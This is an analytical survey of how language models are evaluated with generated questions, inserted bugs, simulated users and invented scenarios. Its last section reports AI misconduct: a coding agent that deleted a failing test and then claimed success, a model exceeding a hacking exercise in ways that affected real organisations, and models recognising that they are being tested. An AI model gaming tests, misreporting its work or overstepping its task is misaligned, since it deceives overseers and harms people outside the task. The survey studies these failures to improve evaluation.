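Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the measured bias in maths and 80% in general knowledge. Topic choice accounted for 18% and 11%, respectively, and wording style for the rest. Yuan and colleagues also found signs that some of the models had seen the human-written questions in training, so those tests are an imperfect standard for comparison.

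The proposed remedy, SILENCER, uses several language models as question writers. They pool their topics, reword one another's questions and compare their answers before choosing the answer key. The final test takes more questions from writers whose results agree with the group's. The method raised the average correlation between models' scores on generated and human-written tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

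The CondaQA and DROP study fits this explanation. People supplied the answers, so GPT-4-Turbo could not gain from its own mistakes. It scored 3 points higher on its own CondaQA questions than on the originals, while the average gain was 7 points. Its gain on DROP was about average.

FLAME is harder to judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote the questions, averaged about 98% across the 40 machine-learning topics, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 87% for GPT-5.4. The experts checked 15 machine-learning questions on which Gemini or Claude had been marked wrong and found only one wrong answer key, so wrong keys probably explain little of this lead. Gemini may be better at the subject, or it may have written questions that suit it. Having Claude or GPT-5.4 write a second test from the same chapters would help settle this and, at FLAME's prices, would cost about $300.

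## Inserted software bugs and real ones

Evaluators can avoid much of the trouble with answer keys in model-written exam questions by inserting bugs into working code. The original code is then a correct repair, and the program's own tests can check any other repair. It is less certain whether inserted bugs are as hard to find and fix as accidental ones.

### Breaking code by rule

This function charges 5 euros for delivery unless the order comes to at least 50 euros:

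```
def delivery(total):
    if total >= 50: return 0
    return 5
```

If a shop offers free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, changing `>=` to `>` in the code that checks the order total inserts a bug, because a customer who spends exactly 50 euros now pays for delivery. Tests with orders of 20 and 80 euros would still pass, but a test with 50 would fail. Software testers call the altered program a mutant. *SWE-Hub* (2026), which describes Baidu's system for producing coding tasks, lists many rules for making such changes automatically, such as replacing a plus with a minus, adding 1 to a constant, swapping the two branches of a condition, deleting a loop or removing error-handling code.

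Some changes meant to insert a bug do not affect what the program does. *Lecture 2*, a set of course notes, gives the example of a function that finds the smaller of two numbers by returning a if a < b, and b otherwise. Changing the condition to a ≤ b makes no difference, because when the numbers are equal either is the right answer. Generators such as SWE-Hub therefore run the program's tests before and after each change, and keep the change only if a test that used to pass now fails.

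### What software testers found

Long before language models could program, testers used mutants, which are copies of a program with small bugs inserted, to judge how good a set of tests was, because nobody can count the real bugs that a set of tests has missed. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) examined 357 real faults in five open-source programs. Sets of tests that detected more mutants also tended to detect more of the real faults, even after accounting for how much of the code the tests ran.

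Later work both weakened and supported this finding. According to *Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026), a study of a large collection of faults found only weak correlations once it controlled for the number of tests. A larger set of tests catches more bugs of every kind, which can produce a correlation by itself. *Does mutation testing improve testing practices?* (2021) analysed almost 15 million mutants along with past repairs of serious faults, and concluded that mutants would have pointed developers to gaps in their tests that let these faults through.

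All this research used mutants to judge tests. Benchmarks for language models usually give the model the mutant as a task, and a correlation between two ways of judging tests doesn't show that a model which repairs more mutants will repair more real bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (July 2026), a replication, comes closer to that question because it compares models by the tests they write. Models whose tests caught more mutants also caught more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.70 for sets of three tests. The correlation was only 0.35 with a normalised version of the mutant score, and it was weak among sets of tests written by the same model.

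### The same circuit with two kinds of bug

In comparisons of inserted and real bugs, the two kinds usually appear in different code. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) avoids this by using the same design for both. The benchmark, released in November 2026, consists of short modules in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. A model is given a specification and one module and must judge, without running the module, whether it is correct.

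For each of 42 designs, Mahmud used a correct module, a mutant with one change, and a module with what the paper calls a real bug. Twelve models reviewed every module, which gave 504 judgements for each type of module.

| | Mutants | "Real" bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Buggy modules that reviewers missed | 9 (1.8%) | 28 (5.6%) |
| Correct modules that reviewers rejected | 20.6% | 22.0% |

These "real" bugs are failed attempts by Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model, to write the module from its specification. They are natural in that nobody inserted them on purpose, and they are a fair sample for a team that wants to review Qwen's code, but the comparison provides little evidence about bugs that people write.

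Reviewers missed three times as many of these bugs as mutants (28 misses against 9), and ten of the twelve models missed more of these bugs than mutants. One weak reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, accounts for 9 of the 28 missed bugs and 4 of the 9 missed mutants. Without it the totals are 19 and 5, so the gap does not depend on that model. The result is less certain than 504 judgements suggest, because all the models judged the same 42 bugs and a few difficult ones could account for many of the misses.

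Mahmud suggests that a mutant is easier to spot because a single symbol looks wrong, whereas a model's faulty code looks plausible throughout. Memorisation may also help the reviewers, because the correct modules come from a public benchmark that may be in their training data, and a mutant differs from the memorised version in just one place.

The false alarm rate was nearly the same in both comparisons (20.6% and 22.0%). Both used the same correct modules, so the difference only reflects variation between runs. False alarms were a larger problem than missed bugs in this benchmark, since the twelve models rejected 325 correct modules and missed 59 bugs across all 114 designs. GPT-4.1 missed only 2 of the 114 bugs but rejected 67 of the 114 correct modules, so it would have looked like an excellent reviewer on a test made entirely of broken code.

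The models also ranked in nearly the same order with mutants as with Qwen's bugs. On the 42 designs, the rank correlation between the two accuracy scores is about 0.95. Part of this agreement is expected, because half of each score comes from the same correct modules. Most models missed between zero and three bugs of either kind, which is too few to rank them by misses alone.

Mahmud's check of the labels matters for every comparison of inserted and real bugs, because wrong labels can make real bugs look much harder to find than they are. Six further modules had sound logic and had failed their tests only because of quirks in the simulator. Before Mahmud removed them, these six accounted for half of the apparently missed bugs (59 of 118).

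### A drop from 0.847 to 0.066

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, June 2026) reports a far larger gap in code review. The study tested five models on 100 small changes with an inserted bug and 50 real bug-fix changes from projects such as React and Flask. The table shows the models' F1 scores, which penalise both missed bugs and false reports.

| Model | Inserted bugs | Real changes |
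|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.847 | 0.066 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 0.804 | 0.007 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.796 | 0.050 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 0.774 | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.753 | 0.038 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with inserted bugs may overstate models' ability by a factor of up to 12. The samples are small, and the 100 inserted bugs have limited variety because 13 rules produced them from only eight pieces of code. But a drop this large can't be chance, so it needs another explanation.

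The labels are the weakest part. A program labelled the bugs in the real changes by marking every passage that the repair had removed or altered, although programmers often rename things or tidy up code in the same change. Haiku's 92 correct findings and 244 misses imply about 336 labelled bugs. If each item with an inserted bug has one label, the 50 real changes have about 236, or nearly five each. Haiku reported about two problems per real change, so it would have missed more than half of these labels even if every report had been right.

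It is also unclear whether the models saw the bug fixes as submitted or in reverse. There is no mention of reversing them in the description of the method. If the models saw them as submitted, the faulty lines were being removed, and a good reviewer would have had no reason to complain about them.

Size is another possible cause, and the one Kumar and colleagues emphasise. The median inserted item had 5 lines, compared with 117 for the median real change. The size limits and published counts imply that only two of the 50 real changes had fewer than 50 lines, while every inserted item had at most 40. The data therefore can't separate the effect of whether the bug was real from the effect of the length of the change.

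In the same paper, Kumar and colleagues ran Haiku on a benchmark from the company Martian, with 50 real changes and 136 comments that people selected as worth making, and its F1 was 0.364. This comparison is also imperfect because the projects and the judge were different, but a fall from 0.847 to 0.364 is a more believable estimate of the gap than a fall to 0.066.

One of the study's other tables must contain a mistake. It shows Haiku and Sonnet combined finding 22.6% of the bugs and Haiku alone finding 29.3%, which is impossible if the combination keeps everything that either model found. The study supports the modest conclusion that small inserted bugs are easier to review than large real changes. I would not put a number on the difference, and I don't think buyers of review software should either.

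### Learning to insert bugs from old repairs

If mutants are too simple, a generator could learn from bugs that programmers actually made. Reversing any repair in a project's history turns the corrected code back into code with such a bug. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-at-Scale*, reversed 13,407 repairs from 688 projects and trained a small language model on them. Given a correct file, the model writes a change that should break it.

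The system keeps the change if a test that used to pass now fails, and another language model then writes a bug report. In a second version, SWE-at-Scale+, the trained model describes the change in words and a different model makes it. The instructions don't mention that the change will cause a bug, so that the second model's assumptions about bugs don't influence the edit.

To check realism, three software engineers compared generated bugs with real ones from the same code and judged which they would be more likely to see at work. By majority vote, they chose the generated bug in 55.9% of pairs for the first version and 61.2% for the second. Chen and colleagues do not report the number of pairs. If there were about 100, the 55.9% result could easily be due to chance.

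These percentages are also a strange measure of realism. If nobody could tell generated bugs from real ones, the result would be about 50%. A result of 61.2% means the engineers found the generated bugs more typical than real ones. Real bugs can be odd, and a generator that leaves out the odd ones will do well in this comparison. The votes are good evidence that the generated bugs look plausible, but not that the collection has the same mix of bugs as real software.

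The second check was difficulty. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four models solved. SWE-bench Verified contains real bug reports, and experts wrote the DeepSWE tasks for testing.

| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8 | 69.6 | 94.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSWE | 54.4 | 24.3 | 63.4 | 58.7 |
| Bugs from GPT-5.4-mini, prompted to break code | 75.2 | 56.0 | 59.1 | 66.8 |
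| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5 | 31.7 | 42.2 | 44.4 |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2 | 16.8 | 35.3 | 37.0 |

The generated tasks are harder than SWE-bench Verified, but leaked repairs may account for some of that gap. Bad tasks can also lower the solve rate. The model that writes the bug report sees the code of one failing test, so if the bug breaks several functions, the report may describe only one. OpenAI found the same problem in one SWE-bench Verified task. Chen and colleagues had people reject trivial bugs, such as a function with its contents deleted, but they don't report whether an engineer could solve the remaining tasks from the description.

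With only four models, the table also can't establish whether the generated tasks rank models correctly. SWE-at-Scale+ puts the four models in the same order as SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-at-Scale moves DeepSeek-V4-Flash from third place to first.

### Reports that leave out the cause

A realistic bug can still be an easy task if the bug report reveals the fix. For the delivery function, a report that "the comparison excludes orders of exactly 50 euros" identifies what to change. A customer would write, "I spent 50 euros and still had to pay for delivery."

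SWE-Hub uses one agent to insert bugs and another to write bug reports. The inserting agent looks for code that other parts of the program rely on and rewrites it under a plausible pretext, such as making it faster, so that something breaks elsewhere. The reporting agent describes what happened, what should have happened and how to reproduce the problem. It is not allowed to name the altered function as the cause or suggest a fix, and a filter rejects reports that do.

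The design is sensible, but Baidu's team presents no evidence that it works. *SWE-Hub* reports no solve rates and no human comparison of its bug reports with real ones. Its checks establish that a test fails and that the report passes the filter, but a report can pass both checks without resembling anything a user would write.

The team acknowledges a problem with the first check, which SWE-at-Scale also uses. A generator that keeps only bugs that make an existing test fail discards those the tests can't detect, yet many real bugs reach users because no test caught them.

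For *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) inserted 365 bugs into 40 Python libraries and kept only those that left the existing tests passing. Models had to read the documentation and write new tests that exposed the bugs. When given instructions on the testing method, the models found between 42.1% and 83.4% of them. People reviewed every bug. The team also dropped problems that two reference models had both solved completely, so these percentages partly reflect the difficulty the team chose. Jing and colleagues warn that success on the benchmark is not evidence that a model can find real-world bugs.

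### Real bugs with shorter requests

An evaluator can also keep the real bug and generate only the request. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, August 2026) compared 1,229 benchmark tasks with 718 opening requests that developers had typed to coding agents. Of the developers' requests, 88% contained only a statement of the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link, compared with 7% of the benchmark tasks.

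The researchers then had GPT-5.4 sort the sentences in 381 tasks by type of information, remove most of those sentences and rewrite the rest in a casual style. One long report became "Fix interactive SpanSelector forcing the axes limits to include 0." The code, the bug and the hidden tests stayed the same. Two people checked 100 examples from each stage, and a language model that agreed closely with them checked the whole set.

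Seven models attempted both versions three times. The table shows the average percentage of tasks they solved.

| Model | Original request | Sparse request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 | 45.9 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 | 43.5 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 | 41.6 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 | 44.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 | 40.7 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 | 36.7 | −5.4 |
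| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 | 30.1 | −4.0 |

All seven models did worse, by 6.4 percentage points on average. The order changed a little. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, overtaking two models that had led it by at most one point on the original requests, and the other four kept their places. The rank correlation between the two versions is 0.89, and the same model came first in both. Kim and colleagues stress that rankings are not preserved, and MiMo's gain on Qwen is statistically significant, but they chose that pair from many possible ones. The experiment did not include the strongest models of the time, such as GPT-5.6 and Opus 5.

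Further runs with four of the models showed which missing information caused the loss. Rewriting a bug report casually without removing anything made no difference on average, which suggests that the models weren't relying on memorised wording. Removing the steps to reproduce the bug, the details of the computer system and other extras lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Removing the sentence about how the program should behave lowered them by another 8.0 points. Only about 5% of developers' bug-fix requests contain such a sentence.

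Flaws in the test may account for some of those 8 points. If a user writes only that delivery costs 5 euros on a 50-euro order, the model has to guess whether the limit should include 50 euros or whether the price is wrong, and the hidden tests accept only one answer. A developer at work could ask, but in RealSWE the model gets a single message and cannot ask questions.

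## Simulated users and real users

The sparse requests in RealSWE would matter less if the model could ask the user what was missing. But someone would have to answer in hundreds of conversations for every model. Paying people to do this is slow and expensive, so many evaluators have a second language model play the user. In tau-bench, a well-known test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer cost about 23 cents per conversation in 2024.

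### One task from tau-bench

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline. The model under test, called the agent, receives the company's rules, along with tools for reading and changing its database. The simulated user receives an instruction that the agent can't see.

In one task, the instruction describes a customer called Yusuf Rossi who wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat from the same order. Rossi wants a keyboard with clicky switches and a thermostat that works with Google Home. If the preferred keyboard is unavailable, Rossi will accept a version without a backlight. Rossi also wants everything handled together.

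In the published conversation, GPT-4o is the agent and GPT-4 plays the customer. The customer mentions "a couple of exchanges", refuses to give an email address, and offers a name and postcode instead. When GPT-4o asks for details, the customer describes only the keyboard. The preferred version is out of stock, so the customer settles for the one without a backlight. The customer mentions the thermostat only after GPT-4o has entered this exchange. The shop allows one exchange per order, so the second exchange fails and GPT-4o transfers the customer to a human.

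A program then compares the final database with the one that the correct actions would have produced. In this example, the correct action is a single exchange covering both items, so the agent scores 0. If a customer wants to know something, such as the size of a refund, the program also checks that the agent's messages contain the right figure.

This check works only if each instruction allows exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues ran trial conversations and rewrote ambiguous instructions. *J-tau* (2026), a paper on a Japanese version of the test, reports that some tasks still have no solution or no single right answer.

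GPT-4o was at fault, because its rules told it to collect all the items first. But if the simulated customer had named both items at the start, GPT-4o would probably have exchanged them together and passed. So an agent's score also depends on when the simulated user reveals information.

### Lost in Simulation

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of user matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent and, on all 115 shop tasks, first changed only the model that played the customer.

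| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 71.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9 |

The same agent scores almost 9 points higher when Sonnet 4.5 simulates the customer than when Sonnet 3.7 does. Sonnet 4.5 may be better at simulating a customer, or its training data may have included the tasks.

The researchers then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer in 18 of the tasks. They had run each task five times with GPT-4o in both roles, and they chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. Each person completed four tasks. Each group had about 40 people, except for a group of 22 older Americans.

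With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, compared with 50% for simulated users on the same tasks. This small difference hides larger ones at individual levels. Seshadri and colleagues measure them with a calibration error:

calibration error = sum over levels of (share of human conversations × |success with people − success with simulated users|)

For the American participants it was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had never succeeded with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks where it had succeeded with simulated users 60% of the time, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time. The researchers conclude that simulation underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

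Part of the error comes from how the tasks were chosen. A task that fails five times out of five has often done so by chance, and it will tend to do better when repeated, even with the same simulated user. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, tasks with k successes out of five would succeed (k + 1) / 7 of the time when repeated, which is 14% for the hardest level and 86% for the easiest. Even a perfect simulator would therefore have a calibration error of about 9 points. The measured error is still larger, and the 39.0% at the fourth level is well below the 57% this formula gives, but each level has only three tasks.

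The same problem affects another result. When the researchers told the simulated users to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, and they attribute this to the change of prompt. On the assumption above, about 11 tasks would also have moved if the researchers had repeated the runs with the old prompt.

### Differences between groups of speakers

The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The table shows the agent's success rate in per cent and the calibration error in points.

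| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard American English | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2 | 41.0 | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2 | 39.9 | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55+ | 52.1 | 33.4 | 14.5 | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. This gap remained significant after adjusting for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Dialect was confounded with race in recruitment, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from how people wrote. In the other three countries, all participants were between 18 and 34. The agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indian participants, 43.7% with Nigerians and 43.5% with Kenyans, with calibration errors of 18.9, 17.6 and 15.6 points respectively. Differences in success between countries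 were not significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users, but for only 24.5% of those with people. In 62.2% of the failed human conversations, the user was at fault, for example by misunderstanding the task or following only part of it. The experiment may have caused some of these mistakes, because participants were acting out instructions about orders they had never placed. Someone who really wants to exchange a thermostat is less likely to forget to ask for it.

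### A larger comparison

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer across all 165 tau-bench tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It succeeded more often, up to 77.8% of the time, when most general-purpose models played the customer. The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more information at once. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

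People also disagreed with the database check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 to be successful, and a third of those that scored 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. A tau-bench score is therefore a poor measure of customer satisfaction. The check may still be right, since a customer may be happy with an agent that has broken the company's rules.

Both studies held the agent fixed when they compared people with simulators. They show that simulated users can give an agent the wrong score, but not whether simulated users would rank several agents incorrectly, which is what a company choosing between two agents needs to know.

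### Medical decisions with real and simulated patients

In medicine, the gap between simulated and real users was larger. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read descriptions of an illness as if it were their own, chose one of five responses from self-care to an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms. Three doctors had agreed on the right response for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

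Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or a health website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. In a third experiment, GPT-4o played the patient and consulted each model, for a total of 300 conversations. The table shows the results as percentages.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
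|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| People using the models | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

The control group chose the right response about as often as the people using models, and did better at naming conditions. Participants scored a point if any condition they named was correct, which favours long lists, and they named only 1.33 conditions on average. Even so, the users clearly did not gain the models' knowledge.

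In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants often left it out of their answers. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

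The simulated patients reproduced part of the loss in naming conditions but none of the loss in choosing a response. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right response or none did.

To see whether simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, Bean and colleagues fitted a line predicting people's accuracy from that of simulated patients. For the choice of response, the slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three models. With a slope of 0.33, the line predicts that people will score 33 percentage points higher on a scenario that every simulated patient got right than on one that every simulated patient got wrong. However, because there were only ten scenarios, the margins of error were between 0.25 and 0.38. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulation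 didn't help identify the difficult scenarios.

All three models date from 2024, and the participants were not actually ill. Newer models would probably do better when tested without users, but this study gives little reason to expect that tests with simulated patients could show whether people benefit from using them.

### Looking human and predicting success

More favourable evidence comes from programming. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses 109 tasks selected from 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents. For each task, the simulated developer receives a list of what the original developer wanted and when they intervened. After each agent turn, it either sends a message or, by default, stays silent. The list ties the simulated developer much more closely to a real person than a general instruction to act like a customer would.

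Four annotators compared pairs of sessions, one with the real developer and the other with the simulated developer, and guessed which was real. They picked the simulated developer in 46% of 312 judgements. The margin of error (40.5% to 51.6%) includes the 50% expected from guessing, so the annotators could not reliably tell the two apart.

But a simulated user can seem human and still make an agent's score inaccurate. A real customer might ask to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat in one message, or mention the thermostat only after the first exchange. Both conversations would look natural to an annotator, but in the tau-bench task the agent would probably succeed in one and fail in the other. The agent's score therefore depends on how often each happens, which nobody can tell from a single conversation. A stilted, overly polite simulated customer may not change the agent's success rate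 if it gives the same information at the same time as a real one.

Zhou and colleagues' results support this distinction. GPT-4o scored only 31.5 out of 100 for similarity to people's communication style, but it had the lowest calibration error in their main table. That error, measured with levels based on all the simulators, was 9.6 points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. When they prompted GPT-5-mini to behave more like their participants, some of its habits became more human, but its calibration error on 50 tasks rose from 18 to 29 points.

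Wu and colleagues found that stronger agents needed fewer corrections from the simulated developer. Claude Opus 4.8 needed 1.38 per session and MiniMax-2.7 needed 2.17. This is encouraging, but real developers would have to work with the same agents on the same tasks to confirm it.

### Following the instructions

A simulated user can also fail in a simpler way, by not following its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measured this on 375 tasks from newer versions of tau-bench. Seven models were each tested as the user, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote four to eight criteria for each task, such as not inventing information, and judged whether the user met them. The fidelity score is the share of conversations in which the user met every criterion.

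The simulated users' fidelity ranged from 60% for GPT-5.4-mini to 86% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The agent's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model simulated the user, a spread of 15.2 points. With one run per task, chance alone would produce a spread of about 6 points. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken its instructions.

The most common fault was giving information too early. One simulated phone customer opened with a name and number before the agent had asked for either. Giving information early lowered the agent's success rate by only 4 points on average, so the fault is hard to detect from the score. But in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call, because the simulated user had done some of the agent's work. More serious faults, such as giving up on the goal, were rarer and lowered the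 success rate by about 51 points.

The judge was not fully reliable either. In the telephone tasks, a separate program found 54 conversations in which the user had skipped a required action, and the judge had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

Jain and Sandhu warn against treating fidelity to instructions as human realism, since a simulator that follows its instructions may still represent real users and their dialects badly. The two goals can conflict. Many real callers give their name before anyone asks, and in *Lost in Simulation* users caused most of the failures in conversations with real people. A simulator that always follows its instructions will never reproduce those failures.

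### Can simulated users show when people trust an answer?

Some studies measure what users decide instead of whether they complete a task. In an experiment called Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the beginning of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up themselves. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) repeated the experiment in October 2026 with language models as simulated users. The table shows the percentage of answers about college mathematics that people and two of the models relied on.

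| Wording of the answer | People | Mistral Small | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.1 | 43.2 | 55.2 |
| Moderately sure | 58.5 | 35.0 | 48.8 |
| Unsure | 14.6 | 13.5 | 0.9 |

Both models relied more on confident answers, as people did. But the gap between the first two levels of certainty was only about 8 points for Mistral Small and 6 for Qwen2.5-72B, compared with 32 for people. Across five subjects and three levels, Mistral Small's reliance rates were off by 22.5 points on average, the smallest error of the four models tested with this method.

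The original study also compared subjects, for example whether people trust an AI system more on mathematics than on law. Mistral Small's estimates of these differences were off by 8.3 points on average. A designer deciding which subjects needed a warning would have done better to assume no difference between subjects, which would have given an error of 4.6 points. Repeating the study with 50 new people would give an error of about 3.5 points.

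Wang and Hu tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and a stronger model might do better. They also had to guess which wording went with which question, because the original study did not publish its individual trials. Describing different kinds of people in the prompt did not solve the problem. For Phi-3.5-mini, it reduced the error in the overall rates from 37.8 to 20.0 points but increased the error in the differences between subjects from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

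## Invented scenarios that test a model's conduct

Tests with simulated users mostly measure whether a model gets a job done. Evaluators also want to know whether it flatters people, lies about its own work, or does harm when it gets the chance. Ordinary test items rarely offer that chance, so evaluators have language models write scenarios that do.

### Why evaluators invent the situations

Misconduct is rare in real records. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found severe cases of misrepresented success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. In one session, the agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported the tests as converted. Many other kinds of misconduct are far rarer, and an unreleased model has no real records.

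Testing a model with real events instead of invented ones can be dangerous. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer enables internet access by default in these tests.

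### Petri and Bloom

Anthropic has released two tools that invent such situations. Petri, from October 2025, is for exploring how a model behaves. A researcher writes a short instruction describing a situation, and an "auditor" model turns it into a conversation with the target model. The auditor plays the user, much like the simulated customers in tau-bench, and makes up the output of any tools the target calls. The auditor can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A "judge" model then scores the transcript for misconduct. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

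Bloom measures how often one particular behaviour occurs, and it works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). One of the paper's examples is "delusional sycophancy", which means going along with a user's fantastical beliefs instead of bringing the conversation back to reality.

1. Understanding: a model reads the researcher's description of the behaviour, along with any example transcripts, and writes an account of how the behaviour arises and why it matters.
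2. Ideation: a model invents scenarios that might bring the behaviour out. One could involve a user who believes they communicate telepathically with their pet. The scenario specifies the user, the target's instructions and any tools.
3. Rollout: a model plays the user and the tools, adapting to the target's replies. It stops when the behaviour appears or the conversation reaches its limit, which is five turns in this example.
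4. Judgement: a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour is present. It can also score other qualities, such as how realistic the scenario was. A further model summarises the whole set.

The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that score at least 7. If five transcripts score 2, 3, 6, 7 and 9, the rate is 40%. Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, using three sets of 100 transcripts for each model and behaviour. They say the four tests took only a few days to develop.

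The simulated user keeps trying until the behaviour appears or the turns run out, and few real users do that, so an elicitation rate of 40% doesn't mean that the model flatters 40% of deluded users. In one of the four tests, the sabotage test, the instructions tell the model to pursue a harmful side goal, such as raising the prices of certain flights in an airline's system. The score therefore reflects whether the model can and will do so on request, not whether it tends to do so spontaneously.

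### How well the judge agrees with people

Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of several judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's with 0.75. With 40 transcripts, the correlation for Opus 4.1 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92, so the order of the two judges is uncertain.

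The 40 transcripts also covered the whole range of scores, which makes agreement easier than in a typical test, where most transcripts may fall at one end. The researchers had refined the judge's instructions by studying these same two models' mistakes, and they acknowledge that this probably helped the models. More reassuringly, Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores, which matter most for a rate with a cut-off at 7. GPT-5 was less consistent and often gave the same transcript a different score when it judged it again.

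In a second check, the researchers instructed a model to show one of ten quirks, such as becoming increasingly cheerful during a conversation, and hid the instruction from the judge. Bloom distinguished the instructed model from the ordinary one for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model turned out to do about as often.

This is a useful but lenient test of Bloom, because Bloom looked for the misbehavior using the same description that the model had been given to produce it. A tendency that a model picks up in training may be subtler, and it won't match a description as closely.

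### The rate depends on the settings

When GPT-5 played the user in place of Opus 4.1, the ever-more-cheerful model scored only about 1 point higher than the ordinary model, compared with about 6 points when the other models played the user. A company that used GPT-5 in that role might have concluded that the quirk hardly existed.

Changing a test's settings can also change how models rank. Gupta and colleagues compared how much four Claude models favoured themselves when acting as a neutral judge. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). Agreement was 0.66 when they varied the number of example transcripts, 0.63 when they varied the length of the conversation, and only 0.38 when they varied how much the evaluating model reasoned. Sonnet 4.5 ranked as the least biased almost every time, while the other three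 changed places.

The number of transcripts can also overstate the amount of evidence. At one setting, Bloom invents ten scenarios and makes five versions of each. If the correlation between versions is 0.5, the formula from the discussion of GSM-Symbolic shows that those 50 transcripts provide only as much information as 50 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 17, independent ones.

Opus 4.1 wrote the scenarios, played the user and judged the results for all 16 models, so the bias found in generated exam questions, towards the model that wrote them, could also occur here.

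### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves well because it recognizes that it is being tested, its score may be a poor predictor of how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and their methods of measuring it give very different numbers.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports the highest rate. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of its conduct.

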